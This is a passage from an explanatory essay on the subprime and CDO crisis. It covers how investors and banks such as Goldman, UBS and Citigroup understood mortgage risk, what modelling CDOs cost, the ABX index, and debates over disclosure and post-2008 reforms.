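Analysts at several banks could estimate what a fall in house prices would do to a pool of subprime loans, and CDO desks at the same banks had lists of the bonds in their portfolios. This division of knowledge was a real cause of the crisis if combining the estimates with the lists would have been prohibitively expensive, but it is a weak excuse if any seriously interested firm could have done so cheaply.

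### Newcomers who read the documents

Michael Burry was a former doctor who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital. In *The Big Short* (2010), the journalist Michael Lewis describes how Burry read the prospectuses of subprime bonds, looked for the riskiest loans, and in 2005 began buying credit default swaps that would pay him if the bonds failed. John Paulson, whose hedge fund had specialized in company mergers, made similar bets on a much larger scale. His fund earned $15 billion in 2007, mainly from these bets, according to MacKenzie.

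Neither man came from the mortgage business, and both worked from documents and data that large investors could get. But *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) points out that they had advantages over the people who bought the bonds. Someone who bets on a collapse expects a large profit and can afford research, whereas the buyer of an AAA tranche earns a fraction of a percent a year. Short sellers also had plenty of time. Banks often sold every tranche of a new mortgage deal within four hours, but short sellers could still bet against it weeks later.

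Burry and Paulson also had an easier question than the holder of an AAA CDO tranche. They needed to find bonds that would fail if house prices stopped rising, while the holder needed to know whether a hundred such bonds would fail together. Most of the well-known short sellers bet against mortgage bonds, although bets against CDOs would have paid even more. Hardie and MacKenzie think the short sellers may have found CDOs hard to analyze too. The short sellers' success shows that an outsider could spot the weak bonds. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have known when they would fail, because skeptics who bet too early and gave up paying the fees did not become famous.

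### Goldman Sachs in 2006

Among the banks, Goldman Sachs came closest to analyzing both layers together. Around 2006 it began modeling mortgage CDOs from the underlying bonds, much as the rating agency specialists did in the unpublished experiment that found a correlation of 0.8. Goldman estimated defaults and correlations from market prices instead of past defaults. An interviewee told Hardie and MacKenzie that the work required a "computer farm" in New Jersey, and they found no other bank using this method.

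In December 2006 Goldman's mortgage department was still $6 billion net long, meaning that it would lose money if prices fell, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months* reports that the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting on December 14 because the mortgage traders had lost money for ten days in a row. The next day the head of the mortgage business told his staff to reduce their holdings of risky loans. Goldman later reversed its position, and its net bet against subprime mortgages reached $13.9 billion, by the subcommittee's count.

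MacKenzie and Spears suggest that the model partly explains this exit, but they call the idea a hypothesis. Lawsuits against Goldman prevented them from interviewing the people involved. Viniar gave a different explanation in *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*. He said that Goldman revalued its positions at market prices every day, that these values began to fall in December, and that those at the meeting reached no firm view about where the market was heading. He said the outcome "had nothing to do with prescience".

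Viniar had a reason to play down any foresight, since senators were accusing Goldman of betting against its own clients. But the timing supports his account. The bank was already developing its model around 2006, yet it cut its exposure only after the losses in December. Its later results also don't look like those of a firm that had seen the whole picture. Viniar said Goldman's revenues from home mortgage products, after losses, were under $500 million in 2007 and negative for 2007 and 2008 combined.

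MacKenzie offers another possible explanation. Several interviewees told him that Goldman, a partnership until 1999, was less rigidly hierarchical than most big banks, which could have helped mortgage and CDO specialists combine what they knew. He could not test this, because other banks would not give researchers the access needed for a comparison.

### What a full analysis cost

Most investors who modeled these deals used Intex, the program that held each deal's payment rules. Intex could calculate one scenario for a tranche of an ordinary mortgage deal in less than ten seconds. Interviewees told Hardie and MacKenzie that even a rough price required about 100,000 scenarios. At ten seconds each, those would take one computer about twelve days, or a hundred computers a few hours.

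Modeling a CDO took far longer, because Intex first had to work through every mortgage deal beneath it. One scenario could take all night. At eight hours each, 100,000 scenarios would take one computer 91 years, and would take a bank with a thousand computers about a month even if they shared the work perfectly. Analysts therefore ran a base case and perhaps three bad scenarios.

Hardie and MacKenzie also compared an investor's income with the number of loans to analyze. The table shows a year's income from $100 million of the best-paying AAA tranche in each of three deals, starting with Citigroup's CMLTI 2006-NC2.

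| | Citigroup deal | Kleros Real Estate Finance I | Timberwolf I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of deal | MBS | CDO | CDO made from other CDOs |
| Interest above Libor | 0.24 points | 0.40 points | 1.30 points |
| Income on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Loans underneath | 4,507 | about 352,000 | about 19.6 million |
| Income per loan | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

From the first deal to the last, the income rises about fivefold and the number of loans more than four-thousandfold. Some CDOs also bought tranches of each other, which created a loop that Intex could not resolve. Because managers could replace a CDO's assets, people who invested in 2005, when subprime loans were generally better, ended up with loans made in 2006 and 2007.

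These figures overstate the work, however, because they count some loans more than once. UBS found only 4,008 mortgage deals inside 420 CDOs, or about 16 million loans at 4,000 per deal, fewer than the 19.6 million counted. An analyst who had studied a deal once could reuse the results for every CDO that held it.

Seeing what would ruin a CDO was also much easier than calculating its price. The slow software made precise valuation hard, but the earlier example, in which a $7 loss on every $100 pool wipes out a CDO made of BBB slices, takes only simple arithmetic. One such scenario was enough to show the danger, provided the analyst thought it worth considering.

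### Bad loans that a buyer cannot find

A dishonest seller might be able to deceive even a buyer with unlimited patience. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) shows that a bank can hide bad loans in a set of CDOs so well that no practical computer search would find them.

1. A bank owns loans in 1,000 classes, each made up of similar borrowers in one area. Fifty of the classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. In the other classes each loan has an even chance of defaulting. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons.
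2. The bank creates many CDOs, each with 100 loans from 100 different classes. A CDO pays in full unless more than 65 of its loans default. With no lemons, about 50 loans default, and the CDO fails about once in a thousand times.
3. If the bank distributes the lemons randomly, each CDO gets about five. The chance of failure is still only about one in 250, so buyers are fairly safe without knowing which classes are bad.
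4. Suppose the bank instead puts 30 lemons into each of a few chosen CDOs. These 30 loans all default, and so do about half of the other 70, for a total of about 65. Those CDOs now fail almost half the time.
5. Buyers can see which classes are in every CDO but not which classes are lemons. Their only clue is that some group of classes appears together in some group of CDOs more often than it would by chance. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 classes from 1,000, far too many to check one by one.

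Computer scientists call this the planted dense subgraph problem, and they widely believe that, for suitable sizes of the hidden group, no method can solve it in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers have proposed basing secret codes on it. If the problem is that hard, buyers will pay too much for rigged CDOs or too little for honest ones. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the seller cheated even after they have lost their money.

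The result depends on several assumptions. No one has proved that the search is always slow. The seller must know which classes are bad, sell many CDOs and arrange the loans deliberately. Loans in different classes must default independently, which excludes the national fall in house prices that made real CDOs fail in 2008. The banks that built those CDOs also kept many of the AAA tranches and lost heavily on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they designed the CDOs to cheat buyers.

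Arora and colleagues do not claim to have found such a trap in a real deal, and they concede that one would be hard to detect in past data. Their result shows that buyers could not rule out this kind of cheating even if every deal were public, but it does not explain why buyers missed a risk that affected all the loans at once.

### The ABX index

From January 2006, the ABX index let people bet on subprime bonds at a public price without analyzing every loan themselves. It had separate indices for different ratings, each covering credit default swaps on 20 bonds from recent large deals. Dealers launched a new series every six months. At a price of 98, a buyer of protection paid 2 percent of the insured amount upfront and then a regular fee. At a price of 60, the upfront payment was 40 percent, so a low price meant that traders expected large losses.

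Before the index, skeptics bought swaps on single bonds in deals that other investors could not see. Many of those swaps were with "synthetic" CDOs, which paid their investors from the skeptics' fees, so bets against subprime lending helped create more CDOs. The index combined everyone's bets into one price. A hedge fund that knew about late payments in Ohio and a bank that distrusted appraisals in California could both push that price down without sharing what they knew.

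- **2006:** The first two series started at 100, and the indices for the lowest-rated bonds, BBB-, stayed near that level for months before slipping slightly in the second half of the year.
- **January 2007:** The third series began trading, and its BBB- index dropped steeply almost at once.
- **Late spring 2007:** The indices fell sharply again.
- **July 2007:** The fourth series began with its BBB- index already below 60.
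- **Early 2008:** Prices implied an almost total loss on the BBB and BBB- bonds in the indices.

Not everyone drew the right conclusion about CDOs from the public price. In July 2007, months after its first steep fall, UBS and the Japanese bank Mizuho bought super-senior CDO tranches from Morgan Stanley at what MacKenzie describes as reasonably close to face value. Those CDOs consisted largely of BBB mortgage bonds of the kind whose prices had collapsed. By then, missing data was no longer the main obstacle, because the buyers could look up the public price but failed to apply it to the CDOs.

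### Whether the index measured losses or panic

Some economists think the index exaggerated the losses because frightened investors were selling. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that changes in the index had little to do with the underlying mortgages. In June 2009, an AAA index cost about 33 cents on the dollar. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace calculated that no default rate could justify this price if lenders recovered more than 34 percent of the debt on a failed loan.

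Saleuddin (2016), in *Should credit risks be marked to market in crisis*, argues that Stanton and Wallace's calculations used unrealistic assumptions. Their simple model allowed for only one period of defaults and assumed a quarter of borrowers would repay early. With three years of defaults and 10 percent repaying early, Saleuddin found plausible combinations of defaults and recoveries that would hurt the AAA bonds. He also found that late payments and past losses explained 89 percent of the variation in prices across three of the four series.

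That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because prices were falling and loans were getting worse over the same period. Gorton and Metrick, and Stanton and Wallace, used a harder test by studying *changes* in prices. Saleuddin also uses analysts' forecasts to show that prices were reasonable at the time, but he reports that JPMorgan revised its forecasts partly because the index had fallen. The index may also have fed back into the real economy. Auditors pressed banks to use it to value their bonds, and critics say the resulting write-downs cut off lending and caused more defaults.

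The disagreement matters most for AAA bonds in 2008 and 2009. Saleuddin accepts that their prices fell further in those years than later losses justified. The BBB prices of 2007 proved much more accurate. By the end of 2014, the BBB bonds in the two 2007 series had lost everything, and those in the two 2006 series had lost about 95 percent. The early falls in the index were therefore a warning of real losses, even if panic deepened the later falls.

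### Cost, skill and the motive to look

Cost was a better excuse for small investors than for large ones. One bank paid $1.5 million a year for Intex. An investor earning $400,000 a year on a $100 million CDO tranche could not justify that, but a bank with $10 billion of super-senior tranches paying 0.25 points above Libor earned $25 million a year. In late 2007, Citigroup told regulators that it had left AAA CDOs out of its calculations of the capital it needed for its trading business. Regulators ordered it to include them, and it spent several months analyzing the loans, according to an account cited by Hardie and MacKenzie. That is too slow for traders who revalue their positions every day, but Citigroup had been building CDOs for years and had time to do the analysis earlier.

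Fewer people had the skill to interpret the data than had access to it. To see the whole picture, an analyst had to know both that subprime loans were deteriorating and that CDO ratings were based on the assumption that the bonds would mostly not fail together. The Morgan Stanley traders who bet against BBB bonds understood the first point but missed the second.

Few people had a strong reason to acquire both kinds of knowledge. AAA investors had relied on the buyers of BBB tranches to check the loans, but CDO managers replaced those buyers, and extra research mostly reduced the managers' profit. The rating agencies could have done the research for everyone, but in 2006 Moody's was rating more than two new CDOs every business day and reportedly did not even subscribe to Intex.

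## Where the losses landed and what their holders knew

Much of the loss on mortgage securities fell on the banks that had built them and on AIG, which had insured them, even though bankers and regulators had praised securitization for spreading the risk of home loans among many investors. This counts against the view that sellers expected the losses, because a bank that expects its bonds to fail should sell them all. A bank could easily lose money along with its customers if it shared their mistake or had lost track of the risk.

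### The size of the losses

Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 mortgage CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion. They projected that holders would lose $420 billion, or 65 percent, and 71 percent of that loss had occurred by March 2011. The projected loss was 20 to 29 percent for CDOs issued from 1999 to 2003, 44 percent for those from 2004, and 84 percent for those from 2007. The years 2005 to 2007 accounted for 80 percent of the CDOs and 90 percent of the losses.

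The table gives the average loss for each level of the CDOs. The last column multiplies that average by the amount issued. The result is approximate because the averages count large and small bonds equally.

| CDO tranches | Issued ($ billion) | Average loss | Approximate loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior AAA | 398 | 55% | 219 |
| Junior AAA | 138 | 80% | 110 |
| AA to B | 92 | over 90% | over 83 |

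The senior AAA tranches, supposedly the safest, account for about half of the losses, so their holders were bound to lose the most.

The financial system lost less than the $420 billion total. Almost a third of the CDOs' assets were credit default swaps, and short sellers gained what the CDOs lost on them. Many CDOs also owned pieces of other CDOs, so the total counts some losses twice.

Cordell and colleagues cite a trade publication's tally in which Citigroup wrote down its mortgage CDOs by $34.1 billion, UBS by $21.8 billion, Morgan Stanley by $7.8 billion and Bear Stearns by $2.3 billion. In July 2008 Merrill Lynch sold CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion and lent the buyer most of the price. AIG marked down its super-senior swaps by about $40 billion over 2007 and 2008, mostly because of mortgage CDOs. These six firms account for some $130 billion, although their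 write-downs reflect market prices, whereas the $420 billion is lost principal. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also lists the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA among the biggest losers. Other buyers also lost heavily, as the concealment view predicts, but no buyer outside the CDO business lost on the scale of Citigroup.

### Why AAA mortgage bonds fell so far in price

The AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage securities did much better. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that these bonds had lost an average of 2.3 percent of their principal by the end of 2013.

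The order in which bonds absorbed losses explains most of the gap, as in the $100 pool described earlier. In early 2007, analysts typically expected subprime pools to lose 3 to 5 percent. By Cordell and colleagues' figures, losses of roughly twice that could destroy a CDO made of BBB bonds, while the AAA mortgage bonds could survive losses of five to eight times the forecast.

Griffin notes that the price index of AAA subprime bonds issued in 2007 fell by 75 percent and had regained only half of its original value by the end of 2013. In early 2009 nobody could be sure that losses from foreclosures wouldn't reach the AAA tranches, and in some deals they did. Many holders had also borrowed against their bonds and had to sell when lenders withdrew.

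These bonds paid so little interest that a shortage of buyers alone could cut their price sharply. Take a $100 bond with five years left that pays 1.2 percent a year, and suppose that the only buyers with cash want to earn 11 percent. They will pay:

- (1.2 × 3.70) + (100 / 1.11⁵) = 4.4 + 59.3 = about $64

At 11 percent, $1 a year for five years is worth $3.70 today. The price falls by more than a third even if everyone is certain the bond will pay in full. A holder who could wait got the money back, but a bank that had borrowed overnight against the bond, or had to report its market value every quarter, took the loss at once.

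### How the risk came back to the banks

CDO bankers found few outside buyers for their CDOs. Cordell and colleagues traced between 58 and 74 percent of the CDO tranches rated AA to BBB, by value, into other CDOs, and the Commission found that dealers were left with much of the rest. CDOs also reused the same subprime bonds. The 5,496 BBB bonds in CDOs appeared 36,901 times, partly through swaps, so one failed bond damaged about seven CDOs on average. In this way $64 billion of BBB bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.

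That left the super-senior tranches, which paid too little interest to attract most investors. AIG had insured many of them, but it began to withdraw from the business as house prices peaked. Its staff had seen enough to distrust new deals, though the company kept its swaps on the old ones. Gorton, who had designed AIG's model, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it "seemed kind of odd" to him that Wall Street carried on with new deals. Banks did so by keeping the tranches themselves.

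In late 2008, a company financed mainly by the Federal Reserve bought about $62 billion of the CDOs that AIG had insured, and the banks that had bought the protection received full face value. AIG's insurance subsidiaries also lost more than $20 billion on their securities lending program.

Banks had also moved assets into conduits, companies that bought bonds with money raised from short-term debt. The sponsoring bank attracted lenders by promising to step in if they stopped renewing their loans. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez, whose work Griffin cites, found that the banks had structured these promises to keep their capital requirements low. When lenders stopped renewing in August 2007, the banks had to honor their promises and bore most of the losses. The lenders had assessed the bank's promise more than the bonds behind it, which proved sensible for most of them.

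Citigroup's CDO desk had made similar promises to buy its CDOs' short-term debt. These and related promises totaled $27 billion, more than the $16 billion of super-senior debt the bank held directly, according to a later Citigroup review cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

### UBS: a $50 billion position that the reports left out

UBS wrote down $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, about half of it on super-senior CDO tranches. In April 2008 it published a shareholder report on what had gone wrong. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's lawyers and internal auditors prepared the underlying inquiry with help from outside law firms. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission had ordered that inquiry and then carried out its own. Its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms the bank's main conclusion, that UBS did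 not know how much subprime risk it had until the beginning of August 2007.

The position disappeared from view in several steps:

1. The CDO desk sold the lower tranches of its deals and kept the super-senior ones, which reached about $50 billion by the summer of 2007.
2. For many of these, the desk bought protection that covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, and then counted the whole position as hedged.
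3. Reports to senior managers showed only unhedged positions, so these tranches dropped out.
4. The bank's main risk measure, value at risk, estimates likely losses from past price movements. It treated AAA tranches as almost riskless, so the remaining ones hardly registered either.
5. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of what they could hold.

For a $1 billion tranche, the protection would pay at most $20 million to $40 million. If the tranche lost 55 percent, the average loss for senior AAA tranches, UBS would lose more than $500 million on a position that its managers' reports had listed as zero.

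UBS also lent to its own trading desks at the low rates its strong credit rating earned, regardless of what they bought. Even a tiny margin was therefore worthwhile on a large enough position.

The unit that ran the bank's cash reserve also bought American asset-backed securities. According to the shareholder report, quoted in Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, it did so after UBS's risk staff downgraded Japan in 2002 and the unit had to cut its holdings of Japanese government debt. Its managers thought they could sell the American securities within a month, but UBS later wrote down nearly $2 billion on them.

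The UBS analysts who had warned about subprime bonds gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. After the bank's in-house hedge fund lost money on subprime securities, however, UBS's internal auditors told a risk committee that the layers protecting a super-senior tranche could vanish quickly in a falling market. The committee asked for a detailed study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the market had collapsed.

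The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognized the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken it on for the sake of bonuses. The best support for this finding is that managers added super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits so that they could add more. But both inquiries relied partly on the people involved, and UBS's did not set out to establish individual responsibility. The regulator had also supervised UBS throughout, so it had its own failure to explain.

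Knowing the size of a position did not establish its value. In November 2007 Moody's criticized UBS for valuing its super-senior CDOs with an internal model, which could produce smaller write-downs than using the ABX index, according to *UBS startles market with $14 billion writedown*.

### Citigroup: who knew what, and when

Consultants were one way that confidence in CDOs spread to several banks. Thomas Maheras, who ran Citigroup's capital markets arm, testified that the bank expanded its CDO business after a consulting firm studied its bond operations, according to City AM's *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. UBS also followed outside advisers into the CDO market, according to a passage from its shareholder report reproduced by the blog The Recapitulator (2008).

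Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive from 2003 to 2007, said he had not known of the growing position. He added that news of $40 billion of AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention", as HousingWire reports. Prince had an obvious reason to plead ignorance, but his second remark is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on him. It also weakens the claim that divided knowledge was the main problem at the top of the bank, since it suggests that he thought AAA meant safe and would not have been alarmed by a full report of the position.

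The risk staff relied on the same belief. Murray Barnes (2010), who managed market risk for the business, told the Commission that Citigroup valued its super-senior tranches from the interest paid on similar AAA tranches that had recently sold. This method cannot detect an error shared by the whole market. The BBB bonds under a CDO could lose half their value without changing the result, as long as buyers still paid the old price for new AAA tranches. The CDO desk set the values of its own positions, and a separate finance group checked them.

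Richard Bowen, a Citigroup executive, testified that he had warned the bank's risk staff about bad loans as early as 2006. His warning is good evidence that Citigroup knew about defects in mortgages it was buying. But he worked in consumer lending, not on the CDO desk. A risk manager who believed him would still have had to connect those loans to tranches three steps away in the securitization chain.

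The strongest evidence of concealment at Citigroup concerns what it told its shareholders. Until mid-October 2007 it put its investment bank's subprime exposure at $13 billion or less. In November it disclosed about $55 billion, including the super-senior tranches and promises to buy CDO debt that the earlier figure had left out, and Prince resigned. The SEC accused the bank of misleading investors and said two executives had received the fuller figures. Citigroup paid $75 million in 2010 to settle without admitting or denying the charge. Some people at the bank therefore had the total by the summer or early autumn of 2007. By then the market had stopped working, and nothing in the case suggests they had expected the tranches to fail when the bank acquired them.

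### Whether sellers kept the good deals

Cordell and colleagues compared losses on CDOs from the 17 largest dealers with those from smaller dealers, allowing for each CDO's assets, structure and year. Morgan Stanley's CDOs did worst, with losses 8.4 percentage points higher than those of smaller dealers. Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS completed the bottom four, and all four firms themselves lost heavily on CDOs. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, where traders were betting against subprime mortgages, ranked seventh and eleventh worst, and neither differed reliably from the smaller dealers. This ranking does not fit the idea that banks that foresaw the crash dumped bad deals on their customers. The link between a dealer's own losses and the performance of its CDOs is loose, however, since Merrill Lynch also lost heavily and ranked only ninth worst.

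Faltin-Traeger and Mayer tested the narrower suspicion that investors who held the riskiest slice of one CDO used a later, synthetic CDO to bet against the same bonds. Bonds that appeared first in an ordinary CDO and then in a synthetic one did slightly better than bonds that appeared only in ordinary CDOs, the opposite of what the suspicion implies.

Neither result rules out that the banks misdescribed loans, since a bank could hide what Clayton had told it about a pool and still trust the super-senior tranche of a CDO built from similar pools.

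### Whether traders could profit while their firms lost

Defenders of the concealment view reply that a bank's losses are weak evidence of what its employees knew. Traders could collect bonuses each year on the income from super-senior tranches, while shareholders would bear the loss if the tranches later failed. The economist Raghuram Rajan had warned before the crisis that such pay rewards people for risking unlikely but ruinous losses. Cordell and colleagues think these incentives probably mattered, though they call the banks' willingness to hold so much of this risk the most puzzling part of the episode.

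The timing suggests that the traders did not know a collapse was coming. Someone who expected one in the summer of 2007 had little reason to add tranches that spring, because the year's bonuses would come after the losses. The mid-level securitization managers who bought more houses in 2005 do not seem to have foreseen a crash either.

Another possibility is that banks knew about the danger and accepted it. Jackson and Pernoud (2025), in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*, show in a mathematical model that banks that owe one another money gain by taking the same risks. A bank benefits most from staying solvent when its partners can pay what they owe, so it has little reason to protect itself against a disaster that would ruin them all. This could explain why so many banks held the same kind of asset. It fits UBS poorly, because UBS did not know the size of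 its risk and so could hardly have chosen it.

Even if nobody knew about the risks, pay could still have mattered, because people who earned bonuses on volume had no reason to investigate. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission reported that traders pressed UBS's risk staff for quick approvals, and that those staff tended to carry out their checks "as speedily and sparingly as possible". It took no action against any of the bank's current leaders, but it called the large cash payments to some departing investment bankers "irritating".

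## Whether more information would have prevented the crisis

A law forcing sellers to publish everything about their mortgage bonds might have spared buyers research that often cost more than it earned, but the economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström think such transparency can do harm. In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2015), they argue that safe debt works because nobody needs to examine it, and that opacity is useful until bad news makes everyone ask questions at once.

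### What opacity is good for

Suppose a bond promises $100, and there is a 1 percent chance that the loans behind it are bad, in which case it pays $60. The bond is worth:

- (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 60) = $99.60

A buyer of a mortgage bond could pay an analyst $1 to check the underlying loans. The check would save the buyer $39.60 one time in a hundred, so it is worth only about $0.40 and nobody pays for it. The same calculation applies to the seller. Since neither side suspects the other of knowing more, the bond trades almost like cash.

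Now house prices slip, and the chance that the loans are bad rises to 20 percent.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the loans are bad | 1% | 20% |
| Value of the bond | $99.60 | $92.00 |
| Value of checking the loans | $0.40 | $6.40 |
| Most the owner can borrow against the bond without anyone checking | $99.60 | $65.00 |

The bond's owner can borrow only $65 against it. A lender who advances $65 in return for a promise of $66.25 gets $66.25 four times in five and $60 otherwise, which averages $65. Checking the underlying mortgages would save that lender $5 one time in five, or $1 on average, which is exactly what checking costs. If the loan were any larger, checking would be worth more than it costs, and a lender who had not checked would fear dealing with people who had. The owner's borrowing power has fallen by almost $35, although the bond has lost less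 than $8 of its value.

According to this theory, publishing every pool's condition in good times also does harm. Of every hundred owners, 99 would gain 40 cents and one would lose $39.60, perhaps on the day a bill was due. Holmström compares this to De Beers, which sold uncut diamonds in ready-made packets that dealers had to take or leave, so that nobody spent time picking through the stones. In 2015 he wrote that people who call for transparent money markets misunderstand how debt works.

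The theory fits the run of 2007. Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that the average haircut (the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan) in one part of the repo market rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008. But Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker found that haircuts barely moved in another part of that market, where a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. Lenders there kept lending as usual until they abruptly stopped lending to Lehman Brothers.

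The theory is weaker as a defense of the market before 2007. It requires both sides to be equally ignorant, but banks had Clayton's reports on failed loans and their customers did not. It also requires the 1 percent to be roughly right. If the true figure is 5 percent, the chance that Lehman's analysts gave to a fall in house prices, nobody finds out unless someone checks. Gorton himself, with Guillermo Ordoñez, showed in *Collateral Crises* (2014) that the longer lenders go without checking, the more bad collateral builds up and the smaller the shock that can set off a crash.

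### Too few people who could judge

In *Are There Too Many Safe Securities?* (2013), Samuel Hanson and Adi Sunderam model how a crisis can arrive with too few investors able to analyze loans. Investors must decide in advance whether to build that skill. Skilled investors expect a higher return in exchange, so in good times each seller cuts as much of the pool as possible into safe tranches that anyone will buy. Few investors then learn to analyze loans. When times turn bad, unskilled investors leave and there are too few skilled ones to replace them.

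In the $100 pool described earlier, the skilled investors would fund the $22 below the AAA slice. If bad news doubles the cushion that AAA buyers demand, to $44, the same investors can fund only half as many loans. CDOs went further and turned much of the $22 into AAA bonds too. MacKenzie's account of how CDOs displaced the old BBB buyers resembles the model.

No individual seller has a reason to prevent a shortage of skilled investors, because these investors help all sellers in bad times but cost each seller money in good times. Hanson and Sunderam therefore suggest limiting how many safe securities are issued during booms. This would make mortgages more expensive when few people see a problem, and American regulators did not adopt such a limit.

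### The case for disclosure, and Schwarcz's doubt

Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin (2012), in *Securitization, Transparency, and Liquidity*, accept that vague information helps a bank sell new bonds, since buyers who cannot analyze data need not fear rivals who can. But the same vagueness can freeze trading later, when holders need to sell. Because the bank will already have been paid by then, it ignores that harm and discloses less than would be best for the market as a whole. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure because Pagano and Volpin accept most of what Dang, Gorton and Holmström say about the initial sale.

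Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, doubts that investors could have used the information. He argued in 2008 that sellers had disclosed most, if not all, of the risks that brought down the subprime market, but that complexity made those risks very hard to understand. In *Regulating Complexity in Financial Markets* (2009), he explains that each kind of asset needs its own model of defaults, interest rates and early repayment, which move together, and that each refinement of the model adds assumptions that may be wrong.

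Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov (2019) found in *Complexity in Structured Finance* that private mortgage securities from more complex deals defaulted more often but paid no higher yields, so investors seem not to have noticed the extra risk. They think issuers used complexity to obscure poor loans, while Schwarcz thinks it arose mainly because investors wanted higher returns and closely tailored risks.

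Schwarcz also borrows from engineering the idea of tight coupling, in which one failure triggers the next too fast for anyone to step in. Better documents would not have helped a fund that fully understood its bonds but had to sell them immediately. He proposes an institution, paid for largely by the private sector, that would buy securities when a market stops functioning. The Federal Reserve improvised something similar in October 2008, when it began to finance purchases of companies' short-term debt.

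Releasing information helped calm the panic in May 2009, when the Federal Reserve published the results of stress tests on 19 large banks and named ten that together needed about $75 billion more capital. Investors who had distrusted every bank could now tell the weaker ones from the stronger ones. Matthieu Bouvard, Pierre Chaigneau and Adolfo de Motta have since shown in a model why a regulator might reveal more about individual banks in a crisis than in calm times. However, the stress tests came after the panic had started, and the government had also promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise, so the published results were not the only reason the panic eased.

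### Judge's remedy: a shorter chain

Judge suggests that a transaction tax on serial fragmentation nodes, meaning securitizations of securitizations, could shorten the chain. An ordinary mortgage-backed security would be exempt, a CDO would be taxed, and a CDO made from other CDOs would be taxed again. Even a small tax could matter, because the AAA tranche of a mortgage CDO often paid well under half a percentage point above Libor. The tax would also have to cover credit default swaps, or banks could build more synthetic CDOs instead.

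European Union law went further and has banned the securitization of securitizations since 2019, with narrow exceptions. International bank rules agreed in 2009 also doubled the standard capital charge on AAA tranches of such deals. These measures remove the layer that caused most of the damage. They help whichever explanation of the crisis is right, because they do not depend on anyone reading documents or being honest. But they target the structure behind the last crisis, and finance may move elsewhere, as Awrey and Judge warn.

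### How the reforms tried to rejoin the pieces

American lawmakers mostly chose disclosure and incentives. The Dodd-Frank Act directed the SEC to require data on individual loans where investors need it for their own research, and required sellers to keep some of the risk. The table lists the main rules and the gap each one addresses.

| Rule | What it requires | Gap before 2008 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
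| Loan-level data | Up to 270 facts about each mortgage, in a standard format that computers can read | Prospectuses gave averages | Covers only registered deals |
| Outside reviews | Sellers publish reviewers' findings at least five business days before the first sale | Clayton's reports stopped at the bank | Does not set how many loans to check |
| Shared rating data | Sellers put what they give a hired rating agency on a website open to rival agencies | Only the hired agencies saw it | Nobody pays the rivals to use it |
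| Risk retention | Sellers keep 5% of the credit risk | Sellers could pass on every loss | Exempts most home loans |

The rule on outside reviews is the most direct response to the concealment view. It applies to rated deals whether or not the seller registers them, so a bank today could not buy loans that Clayton had failed and keep Clayton's report from investors. Loan-level data is a weaker response, because a hidden second mortgage would still not appear in a file with 270 columns.

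The risk retention rule lets the seller choose which 5 percent to keep. If the $100 pool lost $10, a seller who had kept the bottom $5 would lose all of it, while one who had kept 5 percent of every tranche would lose only 50 cents. Craig Furfine (2020) found that commercial mortgages in deals under the rule were smaller relative to the property's value and had more income to cover the payments. They also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers paid for some of that safety.

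The risk-retention rule doesn't apply to most home loans. It exempts "qualified mortgages", which must have regular payments that eventually pay off the debt, limited fees, and a check that the borrower can repay. In 2011 the regulators proposed also requiring a 20 percent down payment, but lenders and housing groups objected, and the final rule of 2014 dropped it. That left out the protection against the danger Gerardi and colleagues had identified in small down payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can count their own guarantee as retained risk while the government controls them.

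Requiring sellers to retain a larger share would not have solved the problem either, because retention improves a seller's motives without improving its understanding of the risk. UBS kept about $50 billion of super-senior CDO tranches, far more than any rule would have required, and still misjudged them.

The rating reforms have had discouraging results. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies easier to sue and removed their protection from liability for ratings printed in a prospectus. The agencies then refused to let sellers print their ratings. SEC rules required some of those ratings, so sales of registered asset-backed bonds stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that after Dodd-Frank the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings for corporate bonds, and that investors learned less from their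 downgrades. Fear of lawsuits seems to have made the agencies more cautious but no more accurate, at least about companies.

### What loan-level data has achieved

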